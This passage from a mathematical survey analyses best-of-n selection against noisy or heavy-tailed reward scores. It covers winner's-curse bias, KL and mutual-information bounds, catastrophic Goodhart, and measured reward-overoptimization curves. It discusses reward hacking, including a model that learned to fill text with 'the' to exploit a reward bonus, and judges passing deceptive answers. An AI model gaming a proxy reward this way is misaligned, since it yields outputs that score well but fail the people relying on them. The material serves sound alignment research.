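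In this model, noise makes the score misleading and reduces the true gain. With τ = σ = 1, best-of-100 achieves about the same true gain as best-of-16 with a perfect scorer. The gain is 29% smaller than a perfect scorer's at every n, so the absolute shortfall grows with n, from 0.45 at n = 10 to 0.73 at n = 100 and 1.13 at n = 10,000.

### Checking the split against data

A perfect scorer would gain τ·a_n. An imperfect one achieves a fraction

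τ/√(τ² + σ²)

of that, which is also the correlation between score and true reward. A developer who knows this correlation can therefore predict what fraction of the possible gain best-of-n will deliver, whatever the batch size.

The correlation has to be measured among answers to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested a GPT-5 judge on 5,000 prompts with four candidate answers each. Across all answers, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores. Much of that correlation came from prompts where the answers were all good or all bad, which doesn't help with choosing among them. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27, which corresponds to judge errors with a standard deviation about 3.6 times that of true quality.

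The normal model predicts that such a judge recovers 27% of the possible gain, and the measured figure was 21%. Several differences between the data and the normal model could explain the gap. The candidates came from different models or system prompts, and the judge used only about 20 distinct scores, so two-thirds of comparisons between answers were ties. In a separate test with pairs, asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised the recovered share from 21% to 61%.

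Hu and Tang chose the best of each round's rewritten instructions on one set of test items, then used other items to estimate its real advantage over the round's average. The normal model predicted the ratio of real advantage to the advantage measured during selection with an average error of 0.064 across nine settings. Using the actual distribution of true effects instead of a normal one reduced the error to 0.034. With 16 items for selection, the real advantage was between 1% and 51% of the measured one.

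Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found similar evidence in a larger study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They trained reward models on preferences from a much larger model and concluded that optimizing against these reward models behaves like choosing among independent normal variables with noisy feedback.

### Why the log n limit is now loose

For n = 100 and τ = σ = 1, the information bound σ√(2 log n) is 3.03, but the noise in the selected output averages 1.77. The bound is therefore 71% too high, compared with 21% when all outputs have the same true reward.

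The winner's index T still has entropy log n, but the errors alone no longer determine it. The mutual information between T and the errors is therefore less than log n by H(T | errors), the uncertainty about T that remains once the errors are known.

For n = 2 and τ = σ, the reduction can be calculated exactly. Given both errors, the probability that the first output wins depends on the difference between them. Over many batches, this probability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, so the entropy of the choice given the errors averages exactly half a nat. The choice therefore carries log 2 − 0.5 ≈ 0.19 nats of information about the errors. Using 0.19 instead of log 2 lowers the bound from 1.18σ to 0.62σ, while the actual selected noise is 0.40σ.

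By symmetry, the choice also carries 0.19 nats of information about the true rewards. The two amounts add up to much less than 0.69 nats because the winner depends on how the errors compare with the true rewards, and neither list alone is enough to make that comparison.

For larger n, a sharper form of the data-processing inequality for normal variables gives

I(T; errors) ≤ log n · σ²/(τ² + σ²).

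With n = 100 and τ = σ, at most 2.30 of the 4.61 nats can be about the errors, which lowers the bound on selected noise from 3.03σ to 2.15σ. The KL bound also tightens. It limits the winner's score to √(τ² + σ²)·√(2K_n), and a share σ²/(τ² + σ²) of that score is noise, so the bound on selected noise becomes 1.90σ, 7% above the actual 1.77σ.

Russo and Zou show the effect in a simulation with 1,000 candidates, of which 999 have a true value of zero and one has a true value of μ. Each score adds independent normal noise with standard deviation 1, and the candidate with the highest score wins. They raised μ from 1 to 4 and averaged over 1,000 runs at each strength. The entropy of the choice, the bound derived from it and the winner's average error all fell together. Numerical integration for the same set-up gives these values:

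| True value μ | Chance that the real signal wins | Entropy of the choice (nats) | Selected noise | Information bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 6.9 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 12% | 6.4 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 76% | 2.2 | 1.1 | 2.1 |

A signal of μ = 2 barely changes the outcome, because the largest of 999 noise values averages 3.24. At μ = 4, the real candidate usually wins, and when it does, its error is often small.

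The entropy falls here because Russo and Zou fix in advance which candidate is real. In best-of-n, the best output can appear at any position in the batch, so H(T) stays at log n and the information about the errors falls because H(T | errors) rises.

### More samples or repeated scoring

Averaging k scores per output reduces the variance of fresh noise to σ²/k, so the expected true gain becomes

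τ²·a_n/√(τ² + σ²/k).

With a fixed number of evaluations, scoring each output more often leaves fewer outputs to choose from. The table shows the true gain from 100 evaluations when τ = 1.

| Outputs × scores each | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.24 | 1.77 | 1.12 |
| 50 × 2 | 2.12 | 1.84 | 1.30 |
| 25 × 4 | 1.91 | 1.76 | 1.39 |
| 10 × 10 | 1.52 | 1.47 | 1.30 |

With an accurate scorer, scoring every output once works best. At σ = 1, scoring 50 outputs twice is slightly better than scoring 100 once, and at σ = 2, scoring 25 outputs four times gains 24% more than scoring 100 once. Halving the batch from 100 to 50 lowers the expected maximum only from 2.51 to 2.25 standard deviations.

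The table doesn't count the compute used to generate outputs. If generating an output takes as much compute as scoring it once, then generating 100 outputs and scoring each once takes the same compute as generating 50 and scoring each three times. At σ = 1, switching from the first option to the second raises the true gain from 1.77 to 1.95.

As the budget grows, most of it should go to new outputs. Replacing a_n with √(2 log n) and maximizing the gain for a fixed number of evaluations gives a best number of scores per output of about

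k = (σ²/τ²)(log n − 1),

which grows only logarithmically with the batch. This is an approximation for large n, and k cannot be less than 1.

Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on mathematics and science problems in *When To Solve, When To Verify*. Their verifier was a language model that wrote out its reasoning before each verdict, and they averaged up to 32 verdicts per solution. As the budget grew, the best allocation increased both solutions and verifications per solution, but solutions grew 1.5 to 2 times as fast. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* gives their fitted exponents as 0.57 for solutions and 0.39 for verifications, so with ten times the budget, the best allocation has 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verifications of each. The normal model also predicts that most of a larger budget should go to new outputs, but it predicts slower growth in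 verifications. A close match would be surprising, since the model assumes normally distributed rewards and a solution to a mathematics problem is either right or wrong.

Singhi and colleagues also found that verification isn't worthwhile at small compute budgets. In one experiment, taking the most common answer worked better until the verifier had eight times as much computation.

### When repeated scoring doesn't help

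*LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) models a judge's score as true quality plus random noise and asks how to divide a fixed number of queries among answers. This model leaves out fixed error. If the fixed part has variance f² and the fresh part g², averaging k scores leaves an error variance of

f² + g²/k.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) derives the same formula for a panel of k judges, where f² is the variance of the error all the judges share.

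Suppose τ = σ = 1 and half of the error variance is fixed. With 100 evaluations, scoring 50 outputs twice gains 1.70, less than the 1.77 from scoring 100 outputs once. Scoring twice gains more only if more than about 78% of the error variance is fresh.

Using a different judge for the second score can turn some fixed error into error that averages out, but judges also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that accurate models and models from the same developer share more mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies on a standard test of preference judgements. The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight one.

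If scores behaved like these preference judgements and both judges were equally accurate, selecting from 50 outputs would gain 1.72 using two judges with a correlation of 0.42, and 1.82 using two with a correlation of 0.07. In practice the open-weight judges were less accurate, which offsets some of this benefit.

With pass/fail verdicts, judging each answer repeatedly can even make the selected answers worse. Suppose half of all answers are correct and a tenth of the wrong ones are deceptive. A judge passes each correct answer 80% of the time, each deceptive answer 70% of the time, and the other wrong answers never. Of the answers that pass a single check, 92% are correct. A majority vote over many checks passes every correct answer but also every deceptive one, so the correct share falls to 91%.

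The general condition in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* is that voting raises the pass rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This condition held for language-model judges on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges. It did not hold on GPQA, a set of science questions.

### Rescoring the winner

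Shah and Li's remedy, rescoring the winner, gives an unbiased estimate of its quality if the errors are entirely fresh noise.

1. The first scores determine the winner, whose true reward is r and whose first score is r + e.

2. The second score is r + e′, where e′ has mean zero and is independent of the first scores.

3. The choice therefore carries no information about e′, so e′ still has mean zero for the winner, and the second score averages the winner's true reward.

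With n = 100 and τ = σ = 1, the winner's first score averages 3.55 and its second score averages 1.77. Russo and Zou make the same point about datasets. If an analyst explores one part of the data and estimates from another, independent part, the information bound on the bias is zero.

Averaging the two scores would give 2.66, which brings back half of the bias. If the developer instead rescores the ten best outputs and returns the one with the highest second score, that score is inflated too.

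A single second score is unbiased, but its noise has a standard deviation of σ. In Hu and Tang's experiments, scoring the first and final instructions on 64 unused test items removed the average bias from the reported improvement and reduced the typical error from 15.5 percentage points to 5.7. The remaining error was still as large as a typical improvement.

The winner's first score can also give an unbiased estimate if the developer knows τ and σ. Multiplying its distance from the base policy's average by w gives the expected true gain, which in the example is half of 3.55. The error of this estimate has a standard deviation of 0.71, compared with 1 for a second score. The best estimate uses both scores. For τ = σ, it is one-third of their sum, and its error has a standard deviation of 0.58. Hu and Tang applied the same kind of correction with w estimated from the scores. With 16 test items,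 the winners' measured advantages exceeded their real ones by 5.0 points on average before the correction and differed from them by less than 0.6 points after it.

Neither method corrects fixed error that the developer hasn't measured. If half of the error variance is fixed, the selected noise of 1.77 consists of 0.89 fixed error and 0.89 fresh noise, and rescoring removes only the fresh part. Afrin and Shihab prove that analyzing the judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by the same amount, they give the same scores that accurate judges would give if long answers really were better. To tell the two cases apart, the developer needs outside evidence of quality, such as human ratings or a test of whether the answer is correct.

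## When the noise is heavy-tailed, bounded or correlated

When best-of-100 chooses among equally good outputs with independent, continuous errors, the choice carries 4.61 nats of information about the errors, whatever their distribution. But the winner's average error depends heavily on the distribution. It is 1.70 standard deviations for uniform errors, 2.51 for normal errors and 4.19 for exponential errors. If the tail is heavy enough, the standard deviation is infinite and the winner's error grows as a power of n.

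### The expected maximum for five kinds of noise

Uniform errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 lie between −√3 and √3. The highest of n independent uniform draws between 0 and 1 averages n/(n+1), so the largest of n independent errors averages √3(n−1)/(n+1).

The largest of n exponential errors with mean 1 averages 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, or roughly log n + 0.58. The same sum gives the average time until the last of n light bulbs fails, if their lifetimes are exponential with mean 1. On average, the first bulb fails after 1/n, the next after a further 1/(n−1), and so on, until the last bulb fails 1 after the one before it.

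Pareto errors with exponent 2 exceed x with probability 1/x² for every x above 1. Among n such errors, about one exceeds √n, and the largest averages about √(πn).

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study distributions with tails heavier than the exponential's but lighter than the Pareto's. Weibull errors exceed x with probability exp(−x^θ), and the expected maximum of n draws grows like (log n)^(1/θ). Setting θ = 1 gives the exponential distribution, and a smaller θ gives a heavier tail.

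The table gives the expected maximum measured from the mean error. The standard deviation is 1 in every row except the last, where it is infinite.

| Noise | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.70 | 1.73 | levels off at √3 |
| Normal | 2.51 | 3.85 | √(2 log n) |
| Exponential | 4.19 | 8.79 | log n |
| Weibull, θ = 1/2 | 5.94 | 21.3 | (log n)² |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 15.7 | 175 | √n |

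Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 doubles the information in the choice. The noise in the selected sample grows by 2% if the errors are uniform, by 54% if they are normal, and by a factor of 11 if they are Pareto.

### Which bounds still hold

Uniform errors are sub-Gaussian, so the bound σ√(2K_n) holds for them, but it keeps growing with n even though the errors are bounded. If every error lies between −c and c, a simpler argument gives a bound that does not depend on n. The winner's score is at least that of the output with the highest true reward in the batch, and the two errors differ by at most 2c, so the winner's true reward is at most 2c below the highest.

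Exponential errors are not sub-Gaussian, because E[exp(te)] is infinite once t reaches 1. Mroueh covers them with a weaker condition called sub-gamma, under which log E[exp(te)] is at most t²σ²/(2(1 − ct)) for t between 0 and 1/c. The bound on selected noise then gains a term that is linear in the divergence:

σ√(2K_n) + cK_n.

For exponential errors, σ and c are both 1, so the bound is 6.30 at n = 100. Russo and Zou prove a similar result for mutual information: if the sub-Gaussian condition holds only for t between −1/b and 1/b, the selected noise is at most bI + σ²/(2b).

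When the error e is heavy-tailed, E[exp(te)] is infinite for every positive t, and no bound that depends only on KL divergence or mutual information can hold. Best-of-n still multiplies the probability of any error value by at most n, so the winner's average error is at most the average of the largest 1/n of all errors. This bound requires only that the errors have the same distribution and a finite mean.

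| Noise, n = 100 | Selected noise | Bound from K_n | Average of the top 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1.70 | 2.69 | 1.71 |
| Normal | 2.51 | 2.69 | 2.67 |
| Exponential | 4.19 | 6.30 | 4.61 |
| Weibull, θ = 1/2 | 5.94 | none | 6.80 |
| Pareto, exponent 2 | 15.7 | none | 18.0 |

The last column is tighter in every row, but using it requires knowing the tail of the errors, which a developer rarely does.

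### Large errors at almost no KL divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that limiting KL divergence does not limit heavy-tailed error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if its tail falls more slowly than every exponential. They prove that for any such distribution with a finite mean, there is another with an arbitrarily high mean and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original.

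Their construction raises the probability of exceeding a high level t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the mean, because the extra probability lies above t. The divergence is roughly

(c/t) log( (c/t) / P(e > t) ).

If the errors have a heavy tail, −log P(e > t) grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t rises. The divergence stays near c for exponential errors and grows for normal errors.

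Of the Pareto errors in the table, one in 100 million exceeds 10,000, and those that do average 20,000. Raising the probability of these large errors to one in 1,000 increases the mean error by 20, with a divergence of 0.0105 nats. Best-of-100 increases the mean error by only 15.7, with a divergence of 3.62 nats. If the threshold is one million instead of 10,000, the same increase of 20 requires a divergence of only 0.00015 nats.

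Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models that write one token at a time and receive a reward for the finished text. If the proxy score is heavy-tailed and the true reward is light-tailed, some policies very close to the base policy have enormous proxy scores and practically no gain in true reward. The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also added a heavy-tailed bonus for the word "the" to a reward model and trained a small language model with the sum as its reward. The model learned to write text full of "the", with proxy scores above a billion.

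Best-of-n can't produce these policies with a moderate batch. The first example makes extreme errors 100,000 times more likely, which would take a batch of at least 100,000 samples.

Low mutual information likewise doesn't keep the selected noise small when errors are heavy-tailed. Zhang and colleagues construct a rule that picks the top scorer with probability c/log n and otherwise picks at random. For c = 1 and Weibull errors with θ = 1/2, the mutual information is 0.66 nats at n = 10,000 and never exceeds about one nat at larger n. The selected noise averages 2.3 standard deviations at n = 10,000 and grows without limit as n increases. If the errors were sub-Gaussian, it could average at most 1.15 standard deviations at 0.66 nats.

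### True reward among the highest scorers

The winner can be good even if its score contains a large error. Kwa and colleagues also study how the true reward changes when a developer keeps only outputs that score above a threshold t and raises t.

Suppose half of all outputs are good (r = 1), half are bad (r = 0), and the errors are independent of r. The table shows the share of good outputs among those that pass the threshold for standard normal errors, exponential errors with mean 1, and the same Pareto errors as before.

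| Threshold t | Normal | Exponential | Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 73% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | 73% | 64% |
| 10 | 99.99% | 73% | 55% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | 73% | 50.5% |

A bad output needs an error above t to pass, and a good one needs an error above t − 1. With normal errors, the larger error becomes far rarer than the smaller one as t rises, so a high score is strong evidence of quality. With exponential errors, a good output is always e ≈ 2.72 times as likely to pass as a bad one. With Pareto errors, this ratio approaches 1 as t rises. An error above 100 is almost as likely as one above 99, so good and bad outputs pass almost equally often.

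Kwa and colleagues prove both extremes in general. If the error is independent of the true reward, has a suitably regular heavy tail and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true reward, the average true reward of the selected outputs returns to that of the base policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart. Their proof goes through the ways an output can reach a very high score:

- The true reward is ordinary and the error is huge. This is by far the most common case. The error's tail is so flat there that selection barely changes the distribution of true reward.
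- Both are moderately large. With heavy tails, one extreme value is much more likely than two moderate ones.
- The true reward alone is extreme. This is rare because its tail is lighter.
- The true reward is very low. The error then has to be even larger, and such outputs are rare to begin with.

If instead the error is independent and its tail falls faster than every exponential, the average true reward rises without limit as t rises, provided the true reward has no upper limit.

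Gui and colleagues prove how the average true reward under best-of-n behaves as n grows, assuming the true reward is bounded. With normal errors, it approaches its maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it returns to the base policy's average. With exponential-type errors, it levels off in between, at the average true reward under an exponential tilt of the base policy whose temperature is the scale of the errors.

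### From thresholds to best-of-n

If the scores are continuous, best-of-n is exactly threshold selection with the runner-up's score as a random threshold. Given that score, the winner is a random draw from all base-policy outputs that score higher. The runner-up's score rises towards the top of the distribution as n grows, so the limits that Kwa and colleagues prove for high thresholds also hold for best-of-n with large n.

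In the example with good and bad outputs, best-of-100 returns a good output about 94% of the time with normal errors, 73% with exponential errors and 57% with Pareto errors. For best-of-10,000 the figures are about 98%, 73% and 51%.

A developer cannot work out from the limits when the decline begins. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples, giving the error half the standard deviation of the true reward. With normal errors, the true reward rose throughout. They also tried lognormal errors and two kinds of errors from Student's t-distribution, which has heavier tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. In five of these six heavy-tailed settings, the true reward rose at first and began to fall at around 100 or 1,000 samples, and in the sixth it peaked much later. With Lévy errors, whose mean is infinite, selection never raised the true reward significantly.

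Gui and colleagues ran similar simulations with up to 512 samples. With 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, the true reward always peaked and then fell. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512 samples, although their theorem implies it eventually falls. They also prove that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores changes the average true reward of best-of-n by at most nδ times the range of true rewards. A curve that rises up to n = 500 therefore gives little information about flaws in the top 0.001% of scores.

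Zhang and colleagues show that if the proxy scores have Weibull-type tails, best-of-n raises their average by at most order (log n)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-n avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart in this case. But the bound applies only to the proxy score and doesn't protect the true reward. If the errors are independent of a light-tailed true reward and θ is below 1, Kwa and colleagues' theorem still implies that the true reward returns to the base level.

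Compressing the scores, for example by taking logarithms, makes their tail lighter but leaves the winner unchanged. Capping them changes the winner, because all outputs above the cap tie and best-of-n picks one of them at random. With Pareto errors and a cap of 2, best-of-100 returns a good output 80% of the time instead of 57%. A cap does harm when extreme rewards are real. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would ignore very large gains and losses if its rewards were capped.

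### Measured tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two reward models' score distributions. Starling 7B-alpha's scores for 16,000 short texts generated by Llama 2 7B-chat were roughly normal. A smaller model based on Pythia 1.4B also gave roughly normal scores to 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, with a tail somewhat heavier than a normal distribution's.

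They also searched directly for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary text, but Llama would almost never write it. A policy that produced this sequence 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from Llama and would raise the average score by only about 0.02.

More recent measurements agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) collected 5,000 scores from Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail was close to that of a normal distribution. Zhang and colleagues also write that common open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts, and they had to add heavy tails for their experiments.

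These are the tails of scores, but the theorems are about the tails of errors. Kwa and colleagues consider a light-tailed score strong evidence of light-tailed error, though not proof. A sample of 5,000 scores contains little information about outputs rarer than one in 5,000, so it can't support predictions for much larger batches.

Many scorers give scores between 0 and 1, which cannot have a heavy tail in the usual sense. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead estimates how quickly the scores thin out as they approach 1. It converts each score s to 1/(1 − s) and fits a power law to the largest values. The estimate depends on how many values the fit includes, because too few make it noisy and too many bring in ordinary scores that don't follow the power law.

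Gui and colleagues recommend looking at the scores of outputs known to be bad, because a bad output scores high only when the error is large. If the errors are exponential, the share of bad outputs above a given score falls in a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale. With lighter tails the curve gets steeper as the score rises, and with heavier tails it gets flatter.

### Correlated errors

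A scorer may overrate or underrate all the answers in a batch together. Suppose the errors are normal and every pair has correlation ρ ≥ 0. Each error is then the sum of a shared part with variance ρσ² and an individual part with variance (1−ρ)σ².

The shared part adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on which output wins, and it averages zero for the winner as it does for any other output. Only the individual parts matter, and the selected noise is

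σ√(1−ρ)·a_n.

If the outputs are equally good, the errors still determine the winner, and each output is equally likely to win. The choice therefore carries the full log n of information about the errors for any ρ below 1. At ρ = 0.75 and n = 100, the selected noise is 1.25σ, while the bound σ√(2 log n) is 3.03σ, about 2.4 times as large. At this ρ, the bound is more than twice the selected noise for every n, because a_n is always below √(2 log n).

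At ρ = 0.75, the distribution of the winner's own error moves by only about 0.80 nats, which gives 1.26σ in the sub-Gaussian bound. A developer who knows ρ can also tighten the bounds from log n and K_n by replacing σ with σ√(1−ρ), which gives 1.52σ and 1.34σ respectively.

This matters when a developer estimates σ from answers to many different prompts. If three-quarters of the error variance comes from the scorer overrating or underrating all answers to a prompt by the same amount, the relevant standard deviation for best-of-n is half the measured one.

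Errors can also be correlated within groups of similar answers. If 100 answers fall into ten groups of ten and the errors within each group are almost identical, the selected noise is about 1.54σ, as for best-of-10. The choice still carries log 100 of information if tiny differences decide the winner within a group.

### Unequal noise

Best-of-n sampling favours outputs that are harder to score. Suppose 100 outputs are equally good, but the scoring errors have standard deviation 1 for 50 of them and 2 for the other 50. The winner comes from the noisier half about 99% of the time, and its error averages 4.50. If all 100 errors had the average of the two variances, the winner's error would average 3.97.

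The effect is worse when the noisier outputs are also the worse ones. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-n as a contest between the highest-scoring correct answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Let the scores of correct answers be normal with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, and those of wrong answers normal with μ_w and σ_w. If μ_c is above μ_w but σ_w is above σ_c, accuracy rises at first and then falls towards zero. They estimate that the two maxima meet at about

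n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

For example, suppose half the answers are correct. Correct answers' scores have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers' scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.25. Accuracy rises from 50% for a single answer to about 74% at n = 30, then falls to about 67% at n = 1,000. The formula gives n* ≈ 3,000, but the expected maxima meet only at n ≈ 36,000. The estimate is too low because the formula uses √(2 log n), which overstates the maximum of normal variables. The formula also doesn't show where accuracy starts to fall, as Yano and colleagues acknowledge.

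Gui and colleagues prove a general version for normal errors whose standard deviation depends on the true reward. As n grows, the winner's true reward approaches the level at which the scorer is noisiest. If that level is below the base policy's average true reward, best-of-n ends up worse than picking at random. In one of their simulations, this happened by n = 512. A scorer can fail this way even if it ranks most outputs correctly, and one that failed had a rank accuracy of 0.83.

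Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the true reward is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of true reward. The error has a standard deviation of 2 for outputs with a true reward between −1 and 1, and is zero for the rest. Very high scores then come almost entirely from outputs in that middle range, and the true reward of the selected outputs returns to zero as the score threshold rises.

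They suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall even though open reward models appear to have light tails.

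## What measured best-of-n curves show

In best-of-n experiments with trained reward models, true reward usually rises at first as n increases. With some reward models it rises over the whole measured range, with others it peaks and then falls, and with a few it falls from the start. A fall is consistent with the limit on selected noise, which caps the winner's average error. If the reward model tends to overrate worse outputs, true reward can drop while that error stays under the cap.

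### A curve with one peak

In 2022 Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, marking the higher-scoring output in each pair as preferred. They then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labels, ran best-of-n with each proxy and recorded the gold scores of the selected outputs.

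The gold score rose and later fell. With d = √K_n, the gain over the base policy followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. Gao and colleagues chose this formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then ran a new experiment with up to 60,000 samples, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well.

The slope of the curve is α − 2βd, which is zero at

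d = α/(2β).

The score peaks at √K_n = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives α/(2β) as the maximum score.) Since K_n is close to log n − 1, the peak comes at a batch size of about exp(1 + α²/(4β²)).

For an invented proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gain is 0.83 at n = 10, peaks at 1.00 near n = 148, and falls to 0.95 at n = 1,000 and 0.66 at n = 60,000. Most of the fall comes after n = 1,000, which is why the larger experiment was a demanding test. The best n is also very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak from 148 samples to about 1,400.

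The formula can't hold for every n. If the gold scores are sub-Gaussian with parameter τ, best-of-n can move their average by at most √2·τ·d in either direction, and the term βd² eventually exceeds this limit. In the example, with τ = 1, that happens at about 93 nats, far more than any feasible batch can reach.

Larger proxies had smaller values of β, and both constants changed smoothly with proxy size. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The size of the base policy mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but the two peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

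These smooth curves are averages over many prompts. For the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer one proxy scored highest among 10 samples was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100 samples, the top answer was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

### What a fall rules out

By the regressional identity, independent normal errors can't produce a fall if the true rewards are also normal. The same is true for any other distribution of true rewards, because a higher score is still always better evidence of quality. Compare two levels of true reward, a and b, with a below b. A score of s is more likely to come from an output at level b than from one at level a by a factor of

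exp( (b − a)(2s − a − b)/(2σ²) ),

relative to how common the two levels are. This factor grows with s. Increasing n raises the winner's score and so shifts the odds towards better outputs. The argument applies to each prompt separately, and an average of rising curves also rises.

Gui and colleagues extend the result to any independent error whose density has a concave logarithm, which includes Laplace and logistic errors. They also show that whenever a smooth, positive error density lacks this property, there is a two-valued true reward for which a higher score means a worse output on average over some range of scores.

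If the errors and the true rewards are both normal, the true gain is proportional to a_n. The ratio a_n/d barely changes with n, going from 1.30 at n = 10 to 1.32 at n = 100 and 1.34 at n = 10,000. True reward would therefore be almost a straight line when plotted against d, with β close to zero. A clearly positive β means the data depart from this model.

A positive β could come from heavy-tailed errors or from errors that depend on quality. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the average proxy score rose slightly more slowly than a straight line in d. Normally distributed scores would rise slightly faster than a straight line, and heavy-tailed scores much faster. This is evidence against heavy tails, at least over the range they measured.

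Gao and colleagues expect β to come mainly from outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in the training data, the proxy learns to reward length, and selection then favours answers so long that extra length no longer helps. Gao and colleagues interpret the smaller β of larger proxies as a sign of greater robustness, but they did not test this explanation separately.

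### More comparisons raise the peak slowly

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of training data. In September 2026 Aouad and colleagues derived a limit that includes it. Their model has a large set of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation τ. Each response is a suitable answer to a given prompt with probability p. A developer has M comparisons between pairs of responses and uses them to choose an answer, while staying within a KL divergence of K from a base policy that ignores the rewards. The average gain in true reward is then at most

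τ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The proof bounds the gain in two ways:

1. The true rewards are normal, so the argument that limits selected noise also limits the gain in true reward. This gives τ√(2K).

2. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses. The developer knows nothing about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average.

3. On average, at most 2pM of the compared responses suit the prompt. Even a perfect choice among them gains no more than the largest of about that many normal variables, which gives τ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

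Aouad and colleagues also prove that the developer can achieve a constant fraction of a gain of τ√(min{K, log(p√(2M))}) by choosing comparisons well. For a fixed p, the achievable gain is therefore of order τ√(min{K, log M}). Labelling mistakes of the kind assumed in standard preference models change only the constant.

For p = 0.01, the data limit is 2.26τ with 600 comparisons and 4.17τ with 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles it. With 600 comparisons, the KL limit rises above the data limit at about n = 35, so larger batches can't raise the ceiling on true reward.

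This ceiling levels off, but the theorem doesn't predict that it falls. In the construction that reaches the limit, a response's proxy score is its expected true reward given the comparisons. Any choice then has equal expected score and expected true reward, so raising the first also raises the second.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and evaluated them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For each proxy they recorded the highest average gold gain at any tested n, then fitted these peaks with a + b√(log M). Across ten combinations of proxy size, label noise and selection method, the fits had R² values between 0.947 and 0.992. The noisy labels disagreed with the gold model's preference in 33.6% of pairs.

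The fits show that the peak grows slowly with M, but they are weaker evidence that it grows as √(log M) rather than log M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, R² was 0.992 for √(log M), 0.990 for log M, 0.803 for √M and 0.571 for M. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better than √(log M) did. The two functions are hard to tell apart over this range because, when scaled to agree at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. For the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, though, statistical tests favoured √(log M).

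The experiment also adds data differently from the theory. Each training prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so 600 comparisons cover two prompts and 300,000 cover a thousand. Some of the improvement may come from the variety of prompts. The test prompts were new, so the proxies had to generalize from other prompts, whereas in the theory the developer learns from a comparison only about the responses being compared.

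The gold rewards were not normally distributed either. Aouad and colleagues found clear departures from normality in the tails of the scores for four test prompts. All four distributions were skewed towards low rewards, with skewness between −0.75 and −0.22. The slow growth of the peak with M therefore doesn't seem to require normal rewards.

### How many times the curve can turn

Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem about the shape of these curves. For any bounded true reward, they write, the average true reward of best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or has a single turning point. They call the result the "inevitability of reward hacking", but it allows four cases:

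- true reward rises throughout
- it rises and then falls
- it falls and then rises
- it falls throughout

The theorem therefore doesn't say that true reward must eventually fall. With a perfect scorer, for example, it never does.

Even the claim of a single turning point is too strong without a further condition. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of outputs at score quantile u, and suppose that

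Q(u) = u − u¹⁰ + 0.5u¹⁰⁰.

This is never negative and never exceeds 1. Among best-of-n winners, u^k averages n/(n+k), so the average true reward is

n/(n+1) − n/(n+10) + 0.5n/(n+100).

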